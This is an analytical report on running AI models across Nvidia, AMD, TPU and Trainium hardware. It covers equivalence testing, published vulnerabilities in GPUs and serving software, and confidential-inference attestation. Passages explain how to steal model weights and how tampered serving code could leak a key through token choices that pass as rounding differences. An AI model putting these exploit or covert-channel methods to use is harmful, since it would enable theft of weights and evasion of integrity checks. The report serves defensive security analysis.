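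Two other faults overlapped with this one and made it harder to diagnose. Misconfigured TPU servers corrupted some output from three larger Claude models between 25 August and 2 September. A routing error affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Anthropic said that users reported different symptoms on different platforms, and that the reports didn't point to any single cause.

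Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind publicly questioned whether hardware flexibility was worth the damage to development speed and customer experience. The question is fair, though his employer competes with Anthropic and runs mostly on its own chips. Mike Hearn, commenting on Hacker News, noted an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. The published test for the compiler bug only printed its results, so someone had to check them manually.

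### Testing for equal answers

InfoQ quotes Anthropic as having "strict equivalence standards" for its versions of Claude. Those standards can't require identical numbers, because chips round differently. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the size of their arithmetic units.

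Rounding can differ even on one chip. JAX's developers have seen XLA produce slightly different numbers when it calculates part of a program in advance.

These tiny differences can change whole answers. If two tokens have probabilities of 30.01 and 29.99 percent on one chip, their order may flip on another. Once the outputs differ by one token, all the text after it may differ too. A test that compared finished answers word for word would produce constant false alarms.

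A better test gives both chips the same fixed text and compares their next-token probabilities at every position, so that early differences can't build up. The developer has to compare the probabilities both before and after top-k selection, because comparing only the ones the model calculates before that step would have missed the 2025 fault.

Comparing a model's scores on question sets like GSM8K can reveal small differences between chips only with a great many questions. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly on Nvidia GPUs and 89 percent on TPUs. A standard statistical test needs almost 15,000 questions per chip family for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For a drop of a tenth of a percentage point, it needs about 1.4 million. Running the same questions on both chips and comparing the answers in pairs reduces these numbers, but a fault that spoils one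 answer in a thousand could still go undetected in most tests of this kind.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, and in more places.

### Telling tampering from rounding

Tests have to tolerate small differences, so they can also let tampering through. Google publishes the thresholds for one of its tests in *Enterprise-Grade Precision for Long-Context Multimodal Embedding Inference on Cloud TPU*. Su and Kwak (2026) ran an open model on TPUs and compared its output with reference results from other processors. The model turns text and images into vectors (long lists of numbers), and they measured how closely each pair of vectors pointed in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match. Text had to score at least 0.999, and mixtures of text and images at least 0.995.

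For vectors of equal length, a threshold of 0.999 allows a difference of about 4.5 percent of their length, and 0.995 allows 10 percent. A program that deliberately changed every vector by 1 percent would score 0.99995 and pass easily. The thresholds would therefore be nearly useless for detecting sabotage, though they are sensible for checking quality.

An attacker could use this tolerance to leak data. Suppose the top two tokens are nearly tied at one position in a hundred, and a tampered program picks the first to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. An attacker who bought a billion tokens a day would receive 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, a day. At that rate, stealing the 500-gigabyte version of the example model would take about 1,100 years. But tampered software on a host could leak a 256-bit decryption key in 25,600 tokens, and each altered choice would look like an ordinary rounding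 difference. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, which developers may guard less carefully than the key.

A developer can check much more strictly within one chip family. The same program usually produces exactly the same numbers on two chips of the same type if the serving software groups requests the same way, so a difference usually means that a chip is faulty or someone has changed the program. If the compiler produces identical files each time it compiles the same program, the developer can also recompile each program on a separate machine and compare the two files. These checks need separate reference results for every chip family, and they can't detect tampering in the vendor's compiler, because every copy of the compiler would contain it.

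### Google's one main family

Google avoids much of this work. Basile and colleagues write that its TPUs both train and serve Gemini. Google therefore needs far fewer conversions and rarely has to check whether a model answers equally well on two vendors' chips. When XLA has a bug, Google's own engineers can fix it. Google still uses several TPU generations, which need separate programs and some of the same testing.

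The drawback is that a bad compiler update could affect nearly all of Gemini at once, and Google would have few other chips to use instead, whereas Anthropic could move at least some of its traffic. Google does have an advantage in preventing weight theft, because it has fewer software stacks to defend. Most developers can't copy Google's approach because they don't design their own chips and would have to depend on a single supplier.

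Google offers its cloud customers a mix of TPUs and GPUs. Su and Kwak describe a setup that automatically sends requests to GPUs when a customer's TPUs are full.

Gemini also runs on Nvidia GPUs in some places. In April 2025 Google announced that customers would be able to run it on Blackwell GPUs in their own data centres, through Google Distributed Cloud. This suits governments and banks that can't send their data to a public cloud. JAX and XLA also work on Nvidia GPUs, so Google may be able to reuse much of its model code, but it still needs GPU kernels, converted weights and tests to check that this version of Gemini is as good as the one on TPUs.

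These copies of Gemini are also harder to protect than the ones in Google's buildings. The customer's staff can physically reach the machines, and at some sites Google can't watch for an attack or install an urgent patch remotely because there is no outside network connection. RAND's SL3 calls for a small number of central locations, but 100 customers with one site each would mean 100 more buildings holding Gemini's weights. To keep those customers from copying the weights, Google has to rely heavily on Nvidia's hardware protections. Google could also limit the harm from a theft by offering only smaller or older models this way.

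## Security flaws found in GPUs and serving software

When a security flaw is confined to one vendor's chips or software, a developer can switch off that stack and keep serving from the others. If several stacks share a flaw, one attack may work on all of them. Researchers have published examples of both kinds of flaw, and most have a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue of flaws.

### Two flaws in Nvidia's own software

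Developers usually run AI software in containers, which package a program with everything it needs and isolate it from other programs on the machine. Nvidia's Container Toolkit connects containers to the GPU, and part of it runs on the host machine with full administrator rights. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw (CVE-2025-23266) in which this part accepted settings from the container it was preparing. A malicious container could use the flaw to take over the host and gain access to the models of every other customer on it.

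The attacker first had to get a container running on the machine, for example as a customer of a shared cloud or by tampering with a container that a developer later downloaded. The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10. Wiz, a cloud security company that the same article describes as owned by Google, reported the flaw on 17 May 2025, and Nvidia published its security bulletin 59 days later, on 15 July. All toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 need the update. Wiz also lists version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit, as affected, but its workaround treats that version as fixed, so administrators should check the version of the toolkit itself.

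Wiz's other finding that year was in Triton Inference Server, Nvidia's general-purpose serving program, which is unrelated to the Triton kernel language. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains that an error message revealed the name of a private area of memory, and another feature didn't check whether a client should have access to it. An attacker could combine three flaws (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334) to take over the server across the network without logging in. Wiz names model theft as one consequence, though it withheld the last part of the attack. Nvidia fixed the flaws 81 days after Wiz reported them, in version 25.07.

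TPU and Trainium hosts don't need Nvidia's Container Toolkit, so the first flaw couldn't affect them. The Triton flaws are less closely tied to Nvidia's chips. They were in code that passes requests between programs, so they were limited to the Nvidia stack only if the developer didn't use Triton elsewhere.

### Memory corruption on Nvidia GPUs

Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge, in rows packed closely together. Accessing one row rapidly and repeatedly can drain charge from its neighbours and flip some of their bits. Researchers call this Rowhammer and have used it against ordinary computers for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show it working on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. The attack flipped up to eight bits, which could ruin a model's accuracy but didn't reveal its weights.

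*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that did reveal weights. The attack corrupted one of the GPU's page tables, which record the parts of memory that each program may use, so that an ordinary program could read all of the A6000's memory. It then copied the weights of open models, about 16 gigabytes each, in roughly 1.5 minutes per model. At that speed, it would take about 12 minutes to copy the 125 gigabytes that each of eight accelerators holds in the earlier example of a trillion-weight model.

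They also took over the host, because Nvidia's driver used data from the GPU without checking it. They found dozens of places in the driver with this flaw, and their attack worked across driver versions 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. It also worked on two other GPU models, though only with simulated bit flips. They told Nvidia in November 2025, and Nvidia replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, describes two similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which also gave the attacker control of the host.

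Nvidia's main advice was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the memory repair any single flipped bit in a small block. That stopped the earlier attacks, but ECC takes up 6.25 percent of the memory and slows the GPU by up to 10 percent, and some cloud companies leave it off. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then described an attack that bypasses ECC. With ECC off, the attack caused up to 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 758 for the best earlier GPU attack. With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same block, and ECC can't repair them. On an A6000 with ECC on, the researchers needed four days to find suitable bits and then less than two minutes to gain access to memory. The researchers told Nvidia in April 2026 and kept the attack secret until late August at Nvidia's request.

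All of these attacks worked on graphics cards with GDDR6 memory. The accelerators that serve the largest models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead. GPUThor caused no bit flips on the one HBM card the team tested, an Nvidia A30, or on several newer cards, including some with GDDR6. However, the team thinks a more sophisticated attack might work on those cards.

It's also unclear whether Rowhammer should count as an Nvidia flaw. The attacks exploit details of Nvidia's memory controller and page tables, but the underlying weakness is in the memory chips, which accelerator vendors buy from the same few manufacturers. If someone found a reliable attack on one manufacturer's HBM, other attackers might adapt it to TPUs or Trainium.

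The attacker also needs existing access to run code on the GPU, so a developer that keeps outsiders off its machines would mainly have to worry about insiders and intruders who had already broken in.

### LeftoverLocals, a flaw that missed Nvidia

An older flaw affected AMD GPUs but not Nvidia's. Every GPU has a small, fast working memory, and on some GPUs a kernel could read what the previous kernel had left there, even if it belonged to another user. *LeftoverLocals*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2024, disclosed the flaw (CVE-2023-4969). It affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and, according to Google, Imagination. Nvidia and Arm said their GPUs were not affected, and Trail of Bits found no leak on the Intel hardware it tested.

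The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU while the victim was using it. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, that program could collect about 80 megabytes of weights each time a model with 7 billion weights ran. This is less than 2 percent of the model, enough to recognise a public model but far too little to copy a secret one. The leak was a bigger threat to users' privacy than to the weights. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that an attacker could use it to follow another person's conversation with a chatbot.

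AMD took much longer to fix this flaw than Nvidia took to fix the ones Wiz found. Trail of Bits reported it in September 2023. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* dates the first fixes to May 2024, eight months later, and one data-centre chip, the MI210, needed a firmware update from June 2025. AMD rated the flaw as medium in severity, which may explain some of the delay. The protection is off by default, so an updated GPU stays vulnerable until an administrator changes the setting. Turning the protection on slows down GPUs that several programs share.

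### Code that spread between serving programs

Open-source serving programs such as vLLM run on several chip families, so a flaw in one program can affect several stacks. In November 2025, Oligo Security reported that six AI projects handled internal messages in nearly the same unsafe way.

A large model usually runs as several processes that send each other messages, often between machines. These projects packed their messages with pickle, a Python format that can carry instructions as well as data, and the receiving process runs those instructions when it unpacks them. The projects also accepted messages over the network without checking who had sent them, so anyone who could reach the right network port could run code on the server. An attacker running code in a serving program can take the weights without exploiting a second flaw, because the program has already loaded them in readable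 form.

Oligo traced the problem to copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server includes code borrowed from both programs.

| Program | Identifier | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025, by making a newer engine the default |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 |
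| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 |
| SGLang | None at the time | Still incomplete in November 2025 |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None at the time | Still vulnerable in November 2025 |

Each project fixed its own copy of the code, so the first fixes may have helped attackers. After vLLM's flaw became public in May 2025, anyone who knew that SGLang had copied the code could look for the same flaw there, and SGLang still hadn't fixed it completely six months later. A developer that used vLLM on one chip family and SGLang on another would have had the same weakness in both stacks.

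Oligo found thousands of these message ports open to the public internet. The largest AI developers presumably keep theirs on private networks, and they may have replaced much of the open-source code with their own. But SGLang lists xAI, AMD, Nvidia, Google Cloud and AWS as adopters, so at least some of the companies relevant to this report use it in some way.

### The 2026 flaws in SGLang and vLLM

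CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published 13 flaws in SGLang between March and July 2026. Eight came from unpacking pickle files or a closely related format, the same mistake Oligo had described.

Orca Security found the first three (CVE-2026-3059, CVE-2026-3060 and CVE-2026-3989), and SGLang fixed them in version 0.5.10. *CVE-2026-3059* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 as affected by the first flaw. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) covers three more (CVE-2026-7301, CVE-2026-7302 and CVE-2026-7304). CERT/CC notified the maintainers on 2 April and published the flaws after receiving neither a reply nor a patch by 18 May. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability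 through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported another unpatched flaw, CVE-2026-14890.

The most direct threat to weights was among six flaws that CERT/CC published on 30 July. SGLang can broadcast a model's weights to other machines, and if the operator had set no API keys (passwords for programs), a remote attacker could use that feature to copy them all (CVE-2026-15978). No patch existed at publication. The maintainers had started to replace pickle with a safer format by then, but SGLang still used pickle by default.

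A private network and an API key would stop an outsider from using that flaw. They offer much less protection against CVE-2026-22778, a vLLM flaw from February. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) explains that an attacker could run commands on the server by sending it a link to a malicious video, and that an API key doesn't prevent this. An error message revealed where data was stored in memory, and the attacker could use that information to exploit a bug in a video decoder that vLLM took from other software. *CVE-2026-22778* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists versions from 0.8.3 up to the fix in 0.14.1 as affected.

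If a chatbot accepts videos and uses vLLM to decode them, an attacker can send a malicious video the same way any customer sends a request. The server decodes the video before the model processes it, so the video-decoding flaw could be present on any chip family where the developer uses this part of vLLM. Decoding videos on a separate machine that holds no weights would remove most of the danger.

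Administrators can tell vLLM not to run code that comes with a downloaded model, but Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* reports that version 0.14.1 ignored this setting for two types of model. The flaw remained because the fixes for two earlier flaws were incomplete. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes another flaw that malicious models could exploit, which vLLM fixed in version 0.22.0. Both flaws mainly threaten companies that run other people's models.

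### When a second chip family helps

| Flaw | Where it applies | Layer | Access needed | Weights exposed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container Toolkit | Nvidia only | Host machine | Run a container | Yes, including other customers' | 59 days |
| Triton Inference Server | Nvidia's software | Serving software | Network, no login | Yes | 81 days |
| GPUBreach and GPUThor | Shown only on Nvidia GPUs | Accelerator and driver | Run code on the GPU | Yes, all of the GPU's memory | ECC helps but isn't enough |
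| LeftoverLocals | AMD and three other vendors, but not Nvidia | Accelerator and driver | Run code on the same GPU | A small part | 8 to 21 months for AMD's data-centre chips |
| Copied message code | Shared by six projects | Serving software | Reach an internal port | Yes | Piecemeal, from October 2024 |
| vLLM video flaw | Shared wherever vLLM decodes videos | Serving software | Send a video link | Yes | Version 0.14.1 |
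| SGLang weight broadcast | Shared by stacks that use SGLang | Serving software | Network, with no API keys set | Yes, all weights | None at publication |

The flaws confined to one vendor support the worry that every new chip family adds flaws of its own. In 2024, a developer with only Nvidia GPUs could ignore LeftoverLocals. One that then added AMD GPUs had to follow AMD's security bulletins, install the right driver and turn on the protection, and it still had to apply the Container Toolkit fix to its Nvidia stack the following year.

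In return, the developer could have moved its traffic to AMD while it updated the Nvidia machines. But it wouldn't have known to move before the fix, because Wiz and Nvidia kept the Container Toolkit flaw secret for the 59 days until then, as researchers and vendors normally do. A second chip family mostly helps after publication, when the developer has to take machines out of service to update them. It doesn't help if a thief has already used the flaw to copy the weights.

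SGLang's unpatched flaws were different because they became public before a fix existed. Moving away from an affected stack would have been very useful, but moving from Nvidia to AMD wouldn't have helped a developer that used SGLang on both. The developer would have needed a different serving program, which it could also have run on its existing chips. Two serving programs on one chip family may therefore offer more protection against this kind of flaw than one program on two families, unless one contains vulnerable code copied from the other. However, the security team then has to review and patch both programs.

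The copies on different chips may also need patches at different times. AMD's fastest code for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was in a separate branch of SGLang, so someone had to apply each security fix there separately. TPU users also have their own version of SGLang. A flaw from shared code can therefore remain on one chip family after developers have fixed it on another.

### What a short list of flaws can mean

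These cases come mostly from Nvidia's products and open-source serving programs, so they can't show whether TPU or Trainium software is safer. Counting published flaws wouldn't settle the question either, because

published flaws = existing flaws × share that researchers find and publish

The number of published flaws in a stack does not show how many remain unknown. Suppose an Nvidia stack has 100 flaws and researchers publish 40 of them, leaving 60 unknown. If a TPU stack has four published flaws, researchers may have found the same 40 percent of only 10 flaws, leaving six, or 4 percent of 100, leaving 96. The TPU stack could be much safer than the Nvidia stack or considerably less safe.

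The share of flaws that researchers find probably differs between vendors, because it depends on how much access researchers have to the hardware and software. The GPUBreach team worked out where Nvidia's GPUs keep their page tables by modifying the open-source part of Nvidia's driver. The GPUThor team could test its attack with ECC enabled only because it owned an A6000, since the cloud company didn't offer ECC as an option on the GPUs the team rented. Researchers face similar limits with other chips they can only rent.

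Google and Amazon may also have less reason to publish the flaws they find. Nvidia and AMD have to tell customers about a flaw to get them to install the update. When a cloud company fixes a flaw on its own hosts, its customers have nothing to install, and the flaw may never get an identifier.

Trail of Bits suggests that Nvidia may have avoided LeftoverLocals because academics had already found similar memory leaks on its GPUs. If so, a long list of old, fixed flaws is partly a sign of progress, and a chip that few outsiders have studied may still have the kinds of flaws that Nvidia fixed years ago.

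But stronger design may also explain why few flaws have been published in Google's and Amazon's chips. Both companies control the chips and most of the hosts, so they can leave out features that their own services don't need and install fixes without waiting for customers. Amazon plans to sell Trainium systems from late 2027, which should provide some evidence. If the number of published Trainium flaws then rises sharply, a lack of access was probably keeping it down. If it stays low after a few years of serious outside research, that would be a good reason to trust the design.

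## Confidential inference on each chip family

Many of the flaws in drivers and serving software let an intruder take over the host machine, where the weights are normally readable. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights even then. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose memory the machine's owner and operating system can't read. The developer supplies the key to the weights only after the hardware has proved which software is running.

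*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), sets out a reference design for serving models this way. It does not describe how Anthropic serves Claude. The design assumes that the attacker already controls the host, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The attacker could be an intruder, a dishonest cloud employee or the cloud company itself.

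### How a server gets the key

The developer encrypts the weights with a data key. A key service then encrypts the data key with a second key, which it keeps. The encrypted weights and the encrypted data key can sit in ordinary cloud storage until a server needs them.

1. The host starts a protected virtual machine from an image, a file that contains all of its software. The hardware measures the image by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single byte.
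2. The virtual machine creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the measurements and the public key.
3. The virtual machine sends this document and the encrypted data key to the key service, through the host.
4. The key service checks that the signature leads back to the hardware's manufacturer and compares the measurements with a list of approved ones, called reference values. If they match, it decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the virtual machine's public key.
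5. The virtual machine recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the accelerator.

The host carries every message but can't read the data key, because it doesn't have the private key. It also can't substitute its own public key, because that would invalidate the signature.

The hardware measures software in the order in which it loads, and combines the results:

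new value = hash(old value, next component)

A tampered component near the start therefore changes the final value, even if everything that loads later is genuine.

The image contains no secrets, so the cloud company and the developer can both inspect it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic program that can load any model, because it would rarely need to change. This approach is harder on TPUs and Trainium, where each compiled program belongs to one model and reveals its design. A developer could encrypt the compiled programs together with the weights, but those programs process the decrypted weights, so someone still has to approve each one, and the model in the earlier Trainium example needed 22 of them.

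Approving an image is useful only if the image matches the source code that reviewers read. The design addresses this mainly with a reproducible build, in which two parties compile the same code separately and compare the files. If the files are identical, an intruder in one party's build system can't have added anything. The paper also advises starting from an empty image and adding as little outside software as possible, advice that is as hard to follow as RAND's similar rule.

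### Who controls the key service

The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, but it is also the easiest to subvert. Anyone who can edit its policy can approve any machine they choose, so an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can approve their own machine with one edit. The cloud company could also bypass the policy.

A developer can instead run the key service on its own servers, but it then has to protect those servers and write software that correctly checks every vendor's attestation documents. A third option is to run the key service inside a trusted execution environment, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this, though it is difficult to build because some of these environments have no permanent storage.

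Using several clouds makes the choice harder. A developer that uses the built-in key services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft has three services that can each release the key to the same model. One central service avoids this, but it has to check evidence from every chip family, and if it fails, no server can start.

For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline until a server needs to load the weights. This would suit a model that runs on a fixed group of machines, but it would be awkward for a pool like Anthropic's, which may have to start new copies of a model at any time.

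### Native and bridged protection

Accelerators do the arithmetic for large models, so protecting only the CPU's memory achieves little. The design can bring the accelerator inside the protected area in two ways.

With native support, the accelerator has its own trusted execution environment. In the strongest version, only the accelerator can obtain the data key, and the host passes along encrypted weights. In a weaker version, a protected virtual machine on the CPU decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them before sending them to the accelerator. The weights are then readable in two places, so a flaw in either the CPU's protection or the accelerator's can expose them.

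Bridged protection is for accelerators that have no such environment, or whose owner doesn't use it. The hardware either allows only the protected part of the CPU to reach the accelerator, or protects the entire virtual machine, including the accelerator. The second method is simpler, but any program in the virtual machine could give an attacker a way in.

Bridging leaves the weights more exposed, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that the approach "is not airtight". The weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted, so someone with a probe on the connection could copy them. Once they arrive, their safety depends on whether the accelerator blocks debugging tools and other programs from reading its memory. The key service may also be unable to verify which firmware the accelerator is running, so it could release the key to a genuine virtual machine with a compromised accelerator attached.

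The design leaves out the links between accelerators. That is a large omission for models that need eight or more chips, because those links carry intermediate results and sometimes the weights. *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* (Egan, 2025) lists secure links among the main unsolved problems, along with attestation, key management and the protection of accelerator memory.

### The four families in late 2026

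| | Nvidia GPUs (Blackwell) | AMD GPUs (MI400 series) | Amazon Trainium | Google TPUs (Trillium and later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native memory protection | Yes, a firewall without encryption | None documented | None documented | A "hardened platform" for Google's own service |
| Attestation of the accelerator | Yes | None documented | None documented, only of the machine's software | Yes, but only inside Google |
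| Protected links between chips | Yes, but without proof of how the switches are set up | Yes | Promised, with no published details | Encryption between servers, with no published details for chip links |
| Who holds the root keys | Nvidia for the GPU, Intel or AMD for the host | AMD for the host | Amazon | Google, plus AMD for CPU hosts |
| Who has physical access | Many cloud companies and their contractors | Cloud companies and other buyers | Amazon, some test sites, and buyers from late 2027 | Google, smaller clouds, Anthropic's contractors, and Oracle from 2027 |

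A root key is the secret at the top of a chain of signatures, and anyone who holds it can certify an untrustworthy machine as trustworthy.

### Nvidia's confidential mode

Nvidia is the only one of the four that sells native protection to outside customers. The feature first shipped on the H100 in July 2023, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. It is the weaker native version with two protected areas. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the GPU needs a protected virtual machine on the host, built on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the developer of a Blackwell server with Intel CPUs checks one signed report for the virtual machine and another for the GPU.

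The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory, but a hardware firewall stops the host from reading them. The firewall barely slows computation. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. Data transfer between the host and the GPU slowed much more, from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second in one test, because every transfer must pass through an encrypted staging area.

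This slowed most of the tests of serving software by 13 to 27 percent. Part of the loss came from a default vLLM setting that normally saves time by overlapping transfers. Transfers can't overlap in confidential mode, so the setting wastes time there. Turning it off reduced the loss on one model from 21 to 9 percent. Phala employees ran the tests on borrowed hardware, mostly once each, and Phala's software launched the protected machines, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But the results suggest that a confidential Nvidia stack needs tuning beyond what engineers have already done for ordinary Nvidia GPUs.

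Blackwell also encrypts the links between GPUs. On the older Hopper chips, a confidential job that needs several GPUs has to take over the whole linked group. On a B300 server, several customers can share the switches, and a host program called Fabric Manager decides which GPUs can communicate. Yin and Wang point out that customers can't verify this program or the routes it sets. Encryption should limit what a wrong route reveals, but customers still have to trust the host for part of the setup.

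### AMD's GPUs and Amazon's Nitro

AMD makes SEV, one of the two main CPU protections, but its AI GPUs seem to be behind Nvidia's. SEV encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. An extension, SEV-TIO, lets a protected virtual machine check an attached device's identity and configuration before sharing private memory with it. The device has to meet the TDISP standard, which AMD helped develop and which requires the device to keep the customer's data away from the host.

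AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (2026) includes a diagram with TDISP accelerators inside the protected area, but it is much less clear that Instinct, AMD's line of AI GPUs, qualifies as one. AMD's launch announcement for the MI400 series (2026) lists secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs, but neither the announcement nor AMD's product page mentions attestation or a trusted execution environment. Companies usually advertise such features, so a developer should probably plan for bridged protection on AMD unless AMD can show that the GPU supports more.

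Amazon instead tries to prevent the operator from accessing the machine. Its Nitro system moves storage and networking onto separate cards and runs customers' virtual machines on a minimal hypervisor (the program that keeps virtual machines apart). Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, describes hosts that nobody, including Amazon's own staff, can log in to. AWSInsider (2024) quotes Amazon as extending this promise to Trainium. A component that Amazon introduced in 2026 comes with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that virtual machines can't read each other's data. This is unusually strong evidence, but it doesn't cover the Trainium chip.

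Since September 2025, customers have also been able to require attestation from machines with AI chips before Amazon's key service releases a key (AWS, 2025). The evidence covers software, drivers and the boot process, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, but doesn't include a separate report from the accelerator. Before Trainium2 came out, Amazon announced plans to extend its encrypted enclaves from CPUs to accelerators, but Wilson's list of Nitro milestones up to 2026 doesn't include that step.

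Trainium therefore has a well-built form of bridged protection. Its weak point for Anthropic is that Amazon also signs the evidence. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is supposed to work even if the cloud company is dishonest, so it can't rely on evidence that the company signs.

### Do TPUs still lack native support?

According to elsiejang1, a Google representative told a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs didn't yet support on-chip confidential computing, but that more demand might lead Google to plan for it. A month later, Google published a description of a system that comes close to offering this.

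Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini on private data from people's phones. The servers that pass requests along use AMD's CPU protection. The model runs on a "hardened TPU platform", available from the sixth TPU generation (Trillium) onward. Google says the platform's properties are comparable to those of a typical trusted execution environment. Nobody can open a command line on these machines. Google's Titan security chip anchors their attestation, and Google checks the results against its own internal reference values.

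Google hired the security company NCC Group for a 100-person-day review of the system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, found strong protection against rogue employees. They also concluded that Google as an organisation could still access the data, because it builds the TPUs and runs Borg Prime, the central system that decides which servers to trust.

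That protects Gemini's weights well, since Google owns them and mainly has to worry about insiders and intruders. It is less useful to a competitor like Anthropic, and it isn't clear that the hardened platform works outside Google's network, for example in Anthropic's leased data centres.

So it is no longer quite right to say that TPUs lack native support when Google itself uses them, but this still seems true for Google's customers. The confidential accelerators Google sells are Nvidia's. Google Cloud combines Blackwell GPUs with AMD's CPU protection, and one such machine type entered preview in June 2026, according to Google Cloud's release notes. If Google is waiting for customer demand before offering confidential computing on TPUs, Anthropic is in a good position to ask for it because of its large commitments to Google.

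### Four sets of rules

Each family produces different evidence, so the key service needs separate rules for each.

| Family | What the key service has to check | Where the reference values come from |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | An Intel or AMD report for the virtual machine, and an Nvidia report for each GPU | The developer, the CPU vendor and Nvidia |
| AMD | An AMD report for the virtual machine, and device evidence if the GPU provides it | The developer and AMD |
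| Trainium | A Nitro document for the machine image | The developer, with Amazon signing the evidence |
| TPU | Google's internal attestation, with no published equivalent for customers | Google |

A developer that runs its own key service has to write and test the checking software for every row. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* is a guide to doing this for Amazon's machines. A mistake in any of these checks could release the weights to an attacker's machine.

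The number of approved combinations grows in much the same way as the number of builds:

approved combinations = chip generations × host types × software releases in use

Suppose a developer has two generations of Nvidia GPUs, each on both Intel and AMD hosts. It has to accept two software releases at a time because it can't update every machine at once. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. If the other three families each have two generations, one host type and two releases, they add four combinations each, for a total of 20.

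If every chip family got one firmware or software release a month, the developer would have to add 48 sets of reference values a year and remove 48 old ones. With Nvidia alone, it would add 12 and remove 12. With three models under separate key policies, the 96 changes would become 288. The developer would surely automate most of this, but anyone who could change the automated system could then approve a machine of their own.

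Removing old values from the approved list matters as much as adding new ones. Suppose a developer updates all its servers to fix the vLLM flaw that lets attackers take over a server with a malicious video, but forgets to remove the old image from the list. An attacker who controls a host can start the old image, which passes attestation and receives the key because it is unmodified and still approved. The attacker then sends it the video and reads the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. Updating the servers doesn't prevent it, because the attacker chooses which version to run.

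Attestation can also fail without an attack. Some Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off faulty memory channels, which changes their measurements. Nvidia warned that drivers older than r550.127.05 treated these repairs as mismatches. An engineer whose servers won't start at a busy hour has to work out whether the cause is a repair or an attack, and may be tempted to relax the attestation rules temporarily. Operators who use all four chip families have to learn to recognize each family's false alarms.

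New chip families need the most debugging, but trusted execution environments disable debugging tools. A developer could allow a debug mode, but according to the paper, if the weights can be decrypted in that mode, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the protected area too. Most debugging is safer with random weights.

### Does the least secure chip decide?

elsiejang1 argues that a model's weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them. An attacker who can study every stack will naturally pick the easiest.

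If anything, the argument is too optimistic. Suppose each of four stacks has a 3 percent chance of a successful theft each year, and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.97⁴ = 11.5 percent

although no single stack is worse than 3 percent. The weakest stack dominates only when it is much weaker than the others. With three stacks at 1 percent and one at 10 percent, the total is 12.7 percent. Dropping the weakest stack reduces it to 3.0 percent, while dropping one of the better ones reduces it only to 11.8 percent. Real stacks share some flaws, so thefts wouldn't be fully independent and the totals would be somewhat lower.

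But the argument applies to each model separately, and not every model runs on every chip family. OpenAI used Cerebras chips for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, so a thief who broke into that stack would have got one specialised coding model, but not necessarily any others. Anthropic's first port to AMD's MI355X also covered a single Claude model. Apple seems to have chosen hardware for its security when it extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Google Cloud (2026) names Intel and Nvidia as partners in that system, even though Google has plenty of TPUs.

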